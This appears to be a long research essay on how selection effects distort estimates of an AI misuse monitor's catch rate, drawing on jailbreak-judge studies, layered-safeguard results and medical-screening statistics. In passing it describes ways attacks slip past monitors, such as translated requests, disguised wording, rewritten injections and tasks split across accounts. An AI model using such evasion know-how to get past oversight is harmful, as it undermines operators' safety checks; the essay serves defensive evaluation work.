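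When harmless items are mislabelled as attacks, they make up a larger share of a monitor's apparent misses as the monitor improves. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items labelled as attacks, but 100 of them are harmless. A monitor catches 98% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items. It misses 198 real attacks and passes 99 harmless items, so a third of its apparent misses are labelling mistakes. If it caught 99.5% of the real attacks, about two thirds of its apparent misses would be labelling mistakes. A new test made from those misses would mostly penalise monitors for correctly passing harmless items.

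### When the judge gets success wrong

A dataset of successful attacks also depends on the judge that labels them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 model responses. The published rates imply that people considered about 270 of the responses harmful. A classifier trained for this task labelled about 315 as harmful, while three general-purpose language models labelled about 216, 50 and 18.

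The language models were usually right when they called a response harmful, with a precision between 81% and 94%. But their recall, the share of harmful responses they found, ranged from 6% to 65%. Gao used small open models and did not tune their instructions, so better judges may miss far fewer. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false successes, but notes that this does not restore the successes the judge missed.

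The choice of judge can also change the kinds of attack in a dataset. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight kinds of attack, one of which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 translation attacks as successes, while a language-model judge counted four. A check of 50 responses from one model found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

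If a researcher had kept only the attacks that a judge marked as successful, translation attacks would have made up 18% of the dataset with the first judge and about 1% with the second. A monitor that cannot read Zulu would catch a much smaller share of the attacks in the first dataset, largely because that dataset includes attacks that never worked.

### When judge and monitor share blind spots

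A judge that misses many successful attacks can distort a monitor's catch rate if the monitor tends to miss the same attacks. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the dataset will be smaller but the expected catch rate will stay the same.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that different judges tend to fail together. It compared automated judges with human labels and looked at responses that every judge but one had got wrong. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on those responses. These were unusually hard cases, because another automated judge had already marked every response as harmful. Still, accuracy would not have fallen like this if the judges' errors had been independent. Monitors are often the same kind of model as judges, and sometimes the same model, as when Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard in both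 roles.

In the invented example of 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 31% of working attacks. Suppose disguise makes successful attacks harder for the judge to detect, as it does for the monitor, so the judge recognises 90% of the obvious successes but only 40% of the disguised ones.

| | All working attacks | Found by a judge with the same blind spot | Found by a judge with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
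| Obvious, flagged by the monitor | 110 | 99 | 61 |
| Disguised, missed by the monitor | 250 | 100 | 138 |
| Catch rate | 31% | 50% | 31% |

Each judge finds 199 of the 360 successful attacks, but only the first changes the monitor's catch rate. It raises the rate from 31% to 50%, the same as among all attempts, so the selection gap of −19 points disappears from the data. The monitor still misses 250 successful attacks, but the first judge leaves 150 of them out of the dataset.

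False alarms shared by the judge and the monitor can make the monitor look even better. Suppose the first judge also mistakes 10% of the 390 failed obvious attempts for successes, perhaps because the replies repeat alarming words from the request. The monitor flags all 39 of them, and its catch rate rises to 58%. A tester would conclude that the monitor does better on attacks that work than on attacks in general, when it actually does worse.

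Checking whether several judges agree might not reveal the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, on some harmful requests, the judges almost always agreed with one another but consistently disagreed with people. Having people label a sample of both successes and failures would show whether the judge misses the same attacks as the monitor. Labelling only the successes would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the attacks it missed.

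### Attacks that work only some of the time

Many datasets count an attack as a success if it works once. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required a jailbreak to receive ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target model and judge.

The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so they attribute it entirely to the judge, not the attacks. Removing the randomness makes a judge consistent, but the judge may still make the same mistake ten times.

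Results were also unstable in the agent contest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even against the robust Claude and GPT models, only 50% or somewhat more succeeded on the second run. Each rerun involved a new response from the agent and, in most scenarios, a new verdict from a language model, and either could have changed the result.

A dataset maker might keep only attacks that work repeatedly, but this again changes the mix of attacks in the dataset. In the invented example, suppose each try succeeds or fails independently, with a chance of success equal to the success rate for that kind of attempt. The monitor then catches 31% of attacks that work on one try, 24% of those that work twice in a row and less than 2% of those that work ten times in a row. Requiring more successes increasingly favours disguised mild requests, which are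 the most likely to work and which this monitor always misses. The lowest figure might matter for an attacker who gets only one chance and wants a dependable method, but it is less relevant to an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works.

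## Which attacks should a monitor's score describe?

In the invented example, the monitor catches 50% of all attempts and 31% of the attacks that get past the target model. The 31% figure is accurate for those attacks but a poor estimate of the catch rate among all attempts, so whether it is biased depends on which attacks the score is supposed to describe.

Medical researchers have had the same debate about diagnostic tests. Sensitivity, their name for the catch rate, is the share of people with a disease who test positive. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that this definition leaves open which population those people come from. The population matters because many tests detect advanced disease more easily than early disease.

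Researchers often call this variation "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) prefers "spectrum effect", because tests normally perform differently in different groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group, and the mistake is to apply it to a different one.

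Usher-Smith and colleagues use a hypothetical test for bacterial infection to illustrate the problem. Its sensitivity and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) are both 97% in a study of hospital patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms have an infection, the chance that a patient who tests positive is infected would be 78% based on the hospital figures, but 50% based on the general-population figures.

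### The argument for counting only successes

The case for using the 31% figure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only attacks that work on the target model do damage.
2. Attackers discard the attempts that fail and use the ones that work.
3. A monitor's catch rate on working attacks is therefore the one that matters.

Karne defends a version of this argument, writing that catching a request the model would refuse anyway "adds nothing". In Karne's results, a buyer who looked only at the blunt requests would choose the wrong monitor for the target model. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the 647 blunt requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI monitor that applies a written policy, flagged 76%. But the model refused all but 12 of those requests itself. Among the 340 indirect requests that the model answered, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 55%.

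Pramod and colleagues go further in their prompt-injection tests, where a record counts as benign if the agent refused the injected instruction, so flagging it is a false alarm. They took records of agents that had received a hidden instruction and generated several endings for each. The agent obeyed in some of these endings and refused in one. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.99, but those that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52, probably because the same injected text appears in both kinds of record.

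If the operator wants to stop harmful actions, 0.52 is a fair score for the second kind of monitor. But if the operator also wants to know when someone has planted a malicious instruction in an email, the monitor was right to flag the refused injection.

The argument for counting only successful attacks is strongest when the target model and the attacks are fixed and the monitor does nothing but block. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

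### A new target model changes which attacks work

Karne repeated the experiment with a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, compared with 340 for the first model. The text monitors read only the request, so their scores stayed the same. But Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 3.4 times as often as answered ones, down from 6.4 with the first model. For another monitor, Qwen3Guard, the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.4.

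A catch rate on working attacks therefore depends on both the monitor and the target model. An operator who replaces the target model has to measure the rate again, and may find that a different monitor is now the better choice. In the invented example, the original monitor catches 31% of working attacks, while one that flags a random 40% of attempts catches 40%. If the target model stopped refusing, every attempt would work, and the original would catch 50% while the random monitor would still catch 40%.

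Even without a planned replacement, someone might discover a jailbreak that disables most refusals, and then nearly every attempt would work. An operator who wants the monitor as a backup in that case should care about its catch rate on requests the model currently refuses.

### Failed attempts can expose an attacker

A failed attack may do no damage, but it can help an operator prevent the next one. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposed login system, uses failed logins this way. One or two may just be typing errors, but a long run suggests that someone is trying to break in.

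Some AI safeguards also look for patterns over time. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that creating a biological weapon with AI would take weeks or months of interaction. OpenAI's safeguards therefore focus on prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

Suppose that in the invented example, 40 of the 100 disguised severe attacks that work come from accounts that earlier sent an obvious request. The target model refused those earlier requests, so a test that counts only successful attacks leaves them out, even if the monitor caught them. If the operator suspends each account when the monitor flags it, the 40 later attacks never happen. The monitor then prevents 150 of the 360 attacks that would have worked, or 42%, although its measured catch rate on them is still 31%.

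Suspending accounts after a single flag would affect too many honest users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, assuming false alarms are independent. The chance of three or more flags is 8%, which is still high for a service with many users. An operator would need other evidence before suspending an account, such as the content of the flagged requests.

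Attackers can also evade defences that track users by changing accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges this limit but notes that opening and rotating accounts may itself look unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed unrelated customer requests in with its attempts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models.

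Some attacks may produce no failed requests for a monitor to notice. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who splits a hacking task across many accounts so that each request looks harmless by itself. The target model may answer every one. The requests form a working attack only when combined, so a tester who scores them one at a time cannot meaningfully count attacks.

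### Attackers respond to the monitor

The second premise, that attackers keep what works, is often true. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group whose AI agents kept modifying its malware until security products no longer detected it. But this behaviour also undermines the conclusion, because if attackers adapt to a monitor, the attacks that worked before it was introduced may not resemble those that come afterwards.

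Suppose the attackers in the example learn that the monitor flags obvious wording, and all of them switch to disguised requests. With the same success rates as before, 500 of the 1,000 attempts now work and the monitor catches none of them, up from 250 undetected working attacks. If half of the attackers who had used obvious wording gave up instead of switching, the number would be 375. Neither result could have been predicted from the 50% catch rate or the 31% one.

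Evading a monitor can also make an attack weaker. Biswas's rewritten injections almost always escaped the detector, but they worked less than half as often on one target model. A detector can therefore prevent some harm by forcing attackers to use less effective wording, even if it flags almost nothing. Its catch rate on the attacks that still succeed would not reflect this benefit.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards against attackers who knew about them. A guard model reduced the success rate of one attack method from 74% to 3%, but 19% of attacks using another method succeeded against the same guard. The paper concludes that a safeguard's strength depends on the other defences, the attacker and the target model.

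### Four quantities and the questions they answer

An operator might want any of four figures for the 1,000 attempts. If each severe attack that works counts as 10 units of harm and each mild one as 1, the 360 working attacks (250 mild and 110 severe) do 1,350 units of harm. The monitor flags 100 of the mild attacks and 10 of the severe ones. If it blocks what it flags, it prevents 200 units, or 15%.

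The table also shows results for two other target models. One never refuses, and the other refuses every obvious request but responds to disguised requests the same way the present model does.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Present model | Never refuses | Refuses all obvious requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on all attempts | How often does the monitor recognise an attack? | 50% | 50% | 50% |
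| Catch rate on attacks that would work without the monitor | How many successes does it prevent? | 31% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of severity-weighted harm prevented | How much damage does it prevent? | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Harm that remains | How much damage still occurs? | 1,150 units | 2,750 units | 1,150 units |

If the target model stopped refusing, the attempts would cause 5,500 units of harm without the monitor, and the monitor would prevent 2,750 of them, or 50%. The 15% figure is also correct, because the monitor prevents 15% of the harm that gets past the model's present refusals.

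A monitor can prevent a smaller share of the harm without leaving users in more danger. The monitor prevents 15% of the harm with the present model and none with the model that refuses all obvious requests, yet 1,150 units remain in both cases. Its share is highest with the model that never refuses, but more than twice as much harm remains. An operator deciding whether the whole system is safe enough needs the last row of the table. The two rows above it are more useful for deciding whether this monitor is worth its cost.

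The harm-weighted share also depends on how much worse a severe attack is than a mild one. The monitor prevents 31% of the harm if both count equally, and 10% if a severe attack counts as 100 mild ones. However large the weight, the share never falls below 9%, the catch rate on severe working attacks. Reporting results by severity level would let readers apply their own weights.

Severity could also distort the comparison between answered and refused requests. If a model answered mild requests while monitors flagged severe ones, the monitors would seem weak on answered requests even if wording played no part. Karne checked this by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text monitors, taken together, caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Severity can still vary within a category, but differences between categories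 do not explain the whole pattern.

### Defences that miss the same attacks

A negative selection gap also means that the target model and the monitor tend to fail on the same attempts. In the example, 36% of attempts get past the model's refusals and 50% get past the monitor. If these failures were unrelated, 18% of attempts would get past both, but 25% do. The 7-point difference is the negative of the covariance in the selection formula.

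Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general rule for two defences that see the same input. If they let through shares *p*1 and *p*2 of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

share that gets past both = *p*1 *p*2 + ρ√(*p*1(1 − *p*1) *p*2(1 − *p*2)).

Here the correlation is 0.29 and the square root is 0.24, so their product is again 0.07.

The overlap also affects how much credit each defence gets. With neither defence, the attempts would do 5,500 units of harm. Refusals alone prevent 4,150 units and the monitor alone prevents 2,750, but together they prevent only 4,350 because they stop many of the same attacks. Adding the monitor to the refusals prevents only 200 more units, while adding the refusals to the monitor prevents 1,600 more.

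Success-only testing can therefore mislead an operator who is considering removing a defence. Suppose the operator runs two identical copies of the monitor. Each copy catches none of the attacks that get past the other, so each appears useless when tested on those attacks. The operator could safely remove either one, but removing both would let through another 200 units of harm.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance of all safety techniques failing together depends on the correlation between their failures. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures coincide perfectly. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails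 more often.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlaps among monitors for AI agents, using 560 actions that the monitors should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of these judges was paired with a set of text-matching rules, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected.

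A better catch rate did not always improve the combined system. After Yang added new rules, the rule set missed 20% fewer dangerous actions. But when the rules were combined with any three of the four judges, the additions caught nothing that the system had missed without them. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

These actions came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to the monitors. The rules missed 53% of the actions in the collection least similar to the one used to develop them. The rules and judges appear to be independent, but that might not hold against attackers who know the rules.

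Karne also found overlapping failures among monitors that read user requests. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne also tested pairs that flagged a request if either monitor flagged it. With each pair's overall false positive rate held at 1%, none performed better than the best single monitor.

Shared failures don't prove that two defences have the same blind spot, because some goals may be easier to achieve than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on an undefended model, and success on each goal had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. They also found that, in every comparison with enough data to tell, combining measurements of individual safeguards understated how many attacks got through the assembled system. An operator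 who wants to know how much harm remains should therefore attack the whole system.

### When two scores can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines similar problems with attack success rates. It treats a published rate as an estimate of some quantity in a wider population, and argues that rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are meaningful to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. To define the quantity, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals matter, and what resources and information the attacker has.

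Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. For the first method, the researchers sampled 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they sampled a single response. Even a request that rarely works is likely to succeed at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by survival after two years for one and three years for the other.

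The same choice affects a monitor's catch rate on working attacks. In the invented example, suppose each attempt gets one or more independent tries and counts as working if any try succeeds. The monitor catches 31% of attacks that work with one try, 39% with eight tries and 48% with 50 tries. Extra tries help most with obvious severe requests, which the monitor always flags but which rarely work the first time. Two testers with the same monitor, target model and requests could therefore report very different catch rates if they allow different numbers of tries.

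Errors in judging which attacks succeeded can also make a comparison invalid. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two target models. The judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so one model looks much safer. Such errors could also make a monitor's catch rates differ between target models.

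The requests may also fail to represent the intended harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published set. They judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable.

These conditions apply to numbers used for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can also be an "existence proof", where finding one serious failure is useful even if nobody knows how common it is. A collection of successful attacks can serve that purpose well even if it supports no claim about a monitor's overall catch rate.

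### Cancers found between screenings

Undetected working attacks are closely parallel to *interval cancers* in breast cancer screening, which are tumours that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram but before the next scheduled one. *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers* (Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues, 2020) compared them with cancers detected by screening in a study of 69,025 women. Interval cancers were six times as likely to be grade III, the most abnormal-looking grade, and carried 3.5 times the risk of death from breast cancer at any given time.

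Whether mammograms look especially bad at detecting dangerous tumours depends on the comparison group. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that in Norway, women with interval cancers survived about as well as women with breast cancer who had not yet been invited to screening (hazard ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.15). Interval cancers therefore look bad compared with cancers found by screening partly because many of the latter are slow-growing or still at an early stage.

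The same choice arises with attacks. In the invented example, 40% of the working attacks that the monitor misses are severe, compared with 9% of those it catches and 31% of all working attacks. Missed attacks are therefore more than four times as likely to be severe as caught ones, but only about 1.3 times as likely as working attacks in general.

Fast-growing tumours could be over-represented among interval cancers even if mammograms detected every visible tumour. Suppose slow tumours are visible for three years before they cause symptoms, and fast ones for six months. Screening every two years would find all of the slow tumours but only a quarter of the fast ones, so every interval cancer would be fast-growing.

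Breast density provides some evidence for this explanation. Dense tissue can hide a tumour whether or not it is aggressive. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* notes that interval cancers in dense breasts resemble cancers found by screening, while those in low-density breasts are particularly aggressive. We would expect this if many interval cancers in dense breasts were hidden at screening and more of those in low-density breasts grew rapidly.

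The findings are not all consistent. In *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials*, only interval cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram had worse features than cancers found by screening. *Five-Year Overall Survival of Interval Breast Cancers is Better than Non-Interval Cancers* found better survival among women with interval cancers in a Korean registry. But the registry classified only 1.3% of cancers as interval cancers, while Houssami and Hunter found a usual share of 17% to 30% with screening every two years, so the Korean cases may be an unusual subset.

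Radiologists can re-examine the earlier mammogram to check whether an interval cancer was missed. Houssami and Hunter found that radiologists usually classify 20% to 25% of these cancers as missed, and that most of the others were not visible even in hindsight. But this classification depends on what the radiologists know. In one experiment, they classified 24% of the cancers as missed when they did not know which mammograms came from women with interval cancers, and 42% when they also had the later mammograms showing the tumours. People who review a successful attack may likewise see warning signs they would have overlooked in ordinary traffic.

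## Correcting for outcomes that were never observed

Even after deciding which attacks a monitor's score should cover, an operator may lack the outcomes needed to calculate it. When a monitor blocks an attack, nobody learns whether the attack would have worked. Reviewers rarely look at the sessions it lets through, so most missed attacks go unnoticed. Courts, lenders and hospitals have similar gaps in their records, and statisticians have developed corrections for them that work under certain conditions.

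### Blocked attacks and unreviewed sessions

Missing outcomes for blocked attacks are an example of *selective labels*, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

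*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a microlending company. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. If an AI system would have refused one of those loans, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid it. But if the system would have approved an application that the officers refused, there was no repayment record to check.

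Monitors have the same asymmetry. If a new monitor flags a session that the old one let through, investigators can find out what happened in it, but they can't find out what would have happened in a session that the old monitor blocked and the new one would allow. An operator's logs are therefore more useful for deciding whether to make a monitor stricter than whether to loosen it.

When unflagged sessions aren't reviewed, the result is *verification bias*, which is common in studies of medical tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men with lower results. For a monitor, a flag corresponds to a high PSA result, and human review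 to the biopsy.

Reviewing more sessions can fill this second gap but not the first. Reviewers can read an unflagged session to see what the attacker asked for and what the target model did. If the session was blocked, they can still recognise an attack but can't see whether it would have worked.

### Estimating missed attacks from a sample

Suppose a monitor handles 10,000 sessions and flags 200 of them. Reviewers examine all 200 and find 100 attacks. They also examine a random 490 of the 9,800 unflagged sessions and find 2 attacks.

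Counting only the attacks that reviewers found gives a catch rate of 100 out of 102, or 98%. But the reviewers examined only one in 20 unflagged sessions, so the 2 attacks they found there represent about 40. The corrected catch rate is 100 out of 140, or 71%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. Let *N*1 be the number of flagged sessions and *a*1 the share of reviewed flagged sessions that contain attacks. Let *N*0 and *a*0 be the same quantities for unflagged sessions. Then

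corrected catch rate = *N*1*a*1 / (*N*1*a*1 + *N*0*a*0).

Here *N*1*a*1 is 200 × 0.5 = 100, and *N*0*a*0 is 9,800 × 2/490 = 40.

The correction also changes the false positive rate. The monitor had flagged 100 (17%) of the 588 harmless sessions that reviewers saw. The full set of 10,000 sessions includes about 9,860 harmless ones, so the corrected rate is 1%. Without the correction, the monitor wrongly appears to catch almost everything and to raise far too many false alarms.

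Cronin and Vickers show the same reversal in a hypothetical study of 500 patients. Among patients who had a biopsy, an imaging test appears to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%.

The corrected figure is very uncertain because the estimate of 40 missed attacks depends on only 2 sessions. An exact 95% confidence interval for the number of missed attacks runs from about 5 to 144, which corresponds to a catch rate between 41% and 95%. If the sample had contained one attack instead of two, the estimated catch rate would have been 83%. A reviewer who mistook one harmless session for an attack would change the estimate by just as much.

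A sample with no attacks would give a corrected catch rate of 100%, which could be badly wrong. If the monitor had missed 60 attacks, the true catch rate would be 63%, but a random sample of 490 unflagged sessions would still contain none of those attacks about 5% of the time.

Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. In one study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of the 435 participants received the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

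Standard confidence intervals may understate the uncertainty. In simulated studies of 5,000 patients, about 10% of whom had their disease status checked, Cronin and Vickers found that 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 77% of the time. They used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data. If the data contain no missed cases, the new samples won't either.

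### When reviewers choose what to examine

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among sessions with the same monitor result, the decision to review a session is unrelated to whether it contains an attack. Random sampling guarantees this. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that if doctors also use other information about patients to decide whom to refer, the verified patients no longer represent everyone with the same test result.

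Suppose reviewers examined 490 unflagged sessions because users had complained about them, instead of sampling at random. If those sessions contained 20 of the 40 missed attacks, the correction would count each one 20 times and estimate 400 missed attacks. The catch rate would appear to be 20% instead of 71%.

The reviewers could correct for this by treating sessions with and without complaints separately. They would then count the 20 attacks without extrapolating from them to the other 9,310 sessions, but they would still have to examine some of those sessions to estimate how many attacks they contained.

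Operators with several monitors can use a similar approach. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests* extends the correction to three tests, for studies in which any of them can affect who gets checked. For monitors, an analyst would group sessions by which monitors flagged them, estimate the share of attacks in each group from the reviewed sessions, and apply that share to the group's unreviewed sessions. The reviewed sessions must include some that no monitor flagged.

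### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same idea works for other kinds of selection. *Inverse probability weighting* weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being selected. In the session example, each reviewed flagged session counts as 1 and each reviewed unflagged session counts as 20, which again gives 71%.

We can also use it to recover the catch rate among all attempts from the 360 working attacks in the invented example. Here the selection probability is the success rate for each kind of attempt.

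| Kind of attack | Working attacks | Success rate | Weight of each | Attempts represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, mild | 100 | 40% | 2.5 | 250 |
| Obvious, severe | 10 | 4% | 25 | 250 |
| Disguised, mild | 150 | 60% | 1.67 | 250 |
| Disguised, severe | 100 | 40% | 2.5 | 250 |

With the weights applied, the sample again represents the original 1,000 attempts. The monitor flags the obvious attempts, so its weighted catch rate is 50% overall and 50% at each severity level. The weighting removes the selection gap and the false impression that the monitor is worse at catching severe attacks.

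The method works because an attempt with selection probability *p* counts as 1/*p* attempts when it appears in the data. On average, it therefore counts as *p* × 1/*p* = 1 attempt.

Unequal weights make the result less precise. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

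The effective sample size for the 360 working attacks is 1,000² / 7,917, or about 126. This gives the catch rate a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for a simple random sample of 360 attempts. The 110 severe attacks that worked have an effective sample size of only 36.

Most of the loss comes from the ten obvious severe attacks that worked, each of which stands for 25 attempts. The number that work varies by chance from one experiment to the next. The weighted catch rate for severe attacks would have been 41% if 7 had worked instead of 10, and 57% if 13 had.

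### What weighting assumes

Weighting needs accurate selection probabilities, especially when they are small. If an analyst estimated that 8% of obvious severe attempts worked when the true figure was 4%, each of the ten that worked would get a weight of 12.5, and the estimated catch rate for severe attacks would fall from 50% to 33%. An estimate of 2% would raise it to 67%.

Estimating a success rate requires knowing how many attempts failed. If the failed attempts are still available, running the monitor on all of them is simpler than weighting the successes. Weighting is more useful when an organisation has deleted the text of failed attempts but kept counts of each kind, or when running the monitor on everything would cost too much.

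The analyst must also account for every feature that affects both selection and the quantity of interest. Suppose the records for the invented example contained severity but not wording. The analyst would see that 50% of mild attempts and 22% of severe ones worked, and give them weights of 2 and 4.5. The weighted catch rate would be 25%, further from the true 50% than the unweighted 31%. The catch rates would still be 40% for mild attacks and 9% for severe ones, because every attack at the same severity level has the same weight.

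Pan and Pan tested weighting in a case where they knew the true overall pass rate. In their faithfulness test, GLM-5.3 passed 50.7% of the time overall and 58.1% of the time on problems it answered correctly. They weighted the correctly answered problems by the estimated chance of a correct answer, given the number of editable steps. The weighted pass rate was 56.4% or 55.5%, depending on how they estimated that chance, so weighting removed only 23% to 34% of the gap.

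The effective sample size did not reveal this failure. It was 472 with the first set of weights, close to the 515 problems in the selected data. A high effective sample size means the weights are fairly even, but the analyst may still have left out an important variable.

Finally, every kind of attempt must have some chance of entering the data. If the target model refused all obvious severe requests, weighting could not recover them. The working attacks would then represent only 750 attempts, and the weighted catch rate would be 33% overall and 0% for severe attacks. The analyst could not tell from the calculation that 250 attempts were missing.

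Blocking monitors often leave no observed outcomes for high-scoring attacks. If a monitor blocks everything above a fixed threshold, collecting more sessions will not supply those outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes more generally that standard corrections for selection often fail with selective labels, even if the data include every relevant cause.

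### Why missed attacks alone are not enough

A dataset of only undetected working attacks is an extreme case of the same flaw. Attacks that the monitor flagged had no chance of entering the data, so the catch rate measured on this dataset is zero under any weighting.

A company can't work out its monitor's catch rate from records of missed attacks alone, however many it collects. Suppose it has records of 250 working attacks that the monitor missed. In the invented example, the monitor also flagged 110 working attacks, so its catch rate on working attacks was 31%. The company would have the same 250 records if the monitor had flagged no working attacks, a catch rate of 0%, or 10,000 of them, a catch rate of 98%.

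If the company knew that 360 attacks would have worked without the monitor, it could subtract the 250 misses to get 110 catches, a catch rate of 31%. Without that kind of information, it can learn from its records what sort of attack the monitor misses, but not how often the monitor misses one.

### What a causal graph can establish

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives a general test for whether selected data are enough to determine a quantity. The test requires a causal graph that includes the causes of selection. A quantity is *recoverable* if any two populations that fit the graph and produce the same selected data also have the same value of that quantity. The catch rate is not recoverable from data that contain only undetected attacks, because monitors with very different catch rates can produce identical data.

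They prove that the probability of an outcome, given certain features, can be recovered from selected data alone if and only if the graph implies that the outcome and selection are independent given those features. Otherwise, no estimation method or amount of data can recover it without further assumptions.

In the invented example, we can work out the catch rate for severe attempts with a particular wording from working attacks alone, but not the catch rate for all severe attempts. The overall rate is out of reach because wording affects both whether the monitor flags an attempt and whether the attempt works. Among attempts with the same wording and severity, however, flagged attempts are just as likely to work as unflagged ones. Since the monitor catches 100% of the obvious severe attacks that work, it also catches 100% of the obvious severe attempts that fail.

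An analyst can then combine these rates using outside information. Write *c* for the wording and *W* = 1 for a working attack. The formula from Bareinboim and colleagues becomes

P(flag | severe) = sum over *c* of P(flag | severe, *c*, *W* = 1) × P(*c* | severe).

The first factor comes from the working attacks, and the second comes from a sample of all severe attempts. Half of those attempts are obvious, so the catch rate is 100% × 0.5 + 0% × 0.5 = 50%.

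For this calculation, the outside sample only has to show how often each kind of wording occurs. The calculation doesn't require success rates, and nobody needs to know which of the sample's attempts worked or run the monitor on them. The working attacks must still include examples of every kind of wording, and *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its definition of recoverability.

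The graph also has to be correct, which Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge is a lot to ask of a researcher. For instance, if the graph leaves out a language barrier that makes both the monitor and the target model fail, a catch rate could seem recoverable when it isn't.

### Recovering a comparison before the rates

Sometimes an analyst can recover the odds ratio between severity and flags but not the catch rates. This can happen, for example, when selection depends on only one of the two variables. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, give a broader condition for recovering the odds ratio. They note that an analyst who also knows how common one of the variables is can recover differences and ratios between rates.

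The monitor in the earlier example catches 375 of 500 severe attempts and 250 of 500 mild ones, for an odds ratio of 3. If a log includes every attempt the monitor catches but only one in five of those it misses, regardless of severity, the log contains 25 missed severe attempts and 50 missed mild ones.

In the log, the catch rates are 94% for severe attempts and 83% for mild ones, both too high. But the odds ratio, (375/25) / (250/50) = 3, is correct. An analyst who didn't know what share of misses the log contained could still conclude that the monitor is better at catching severe attempts.

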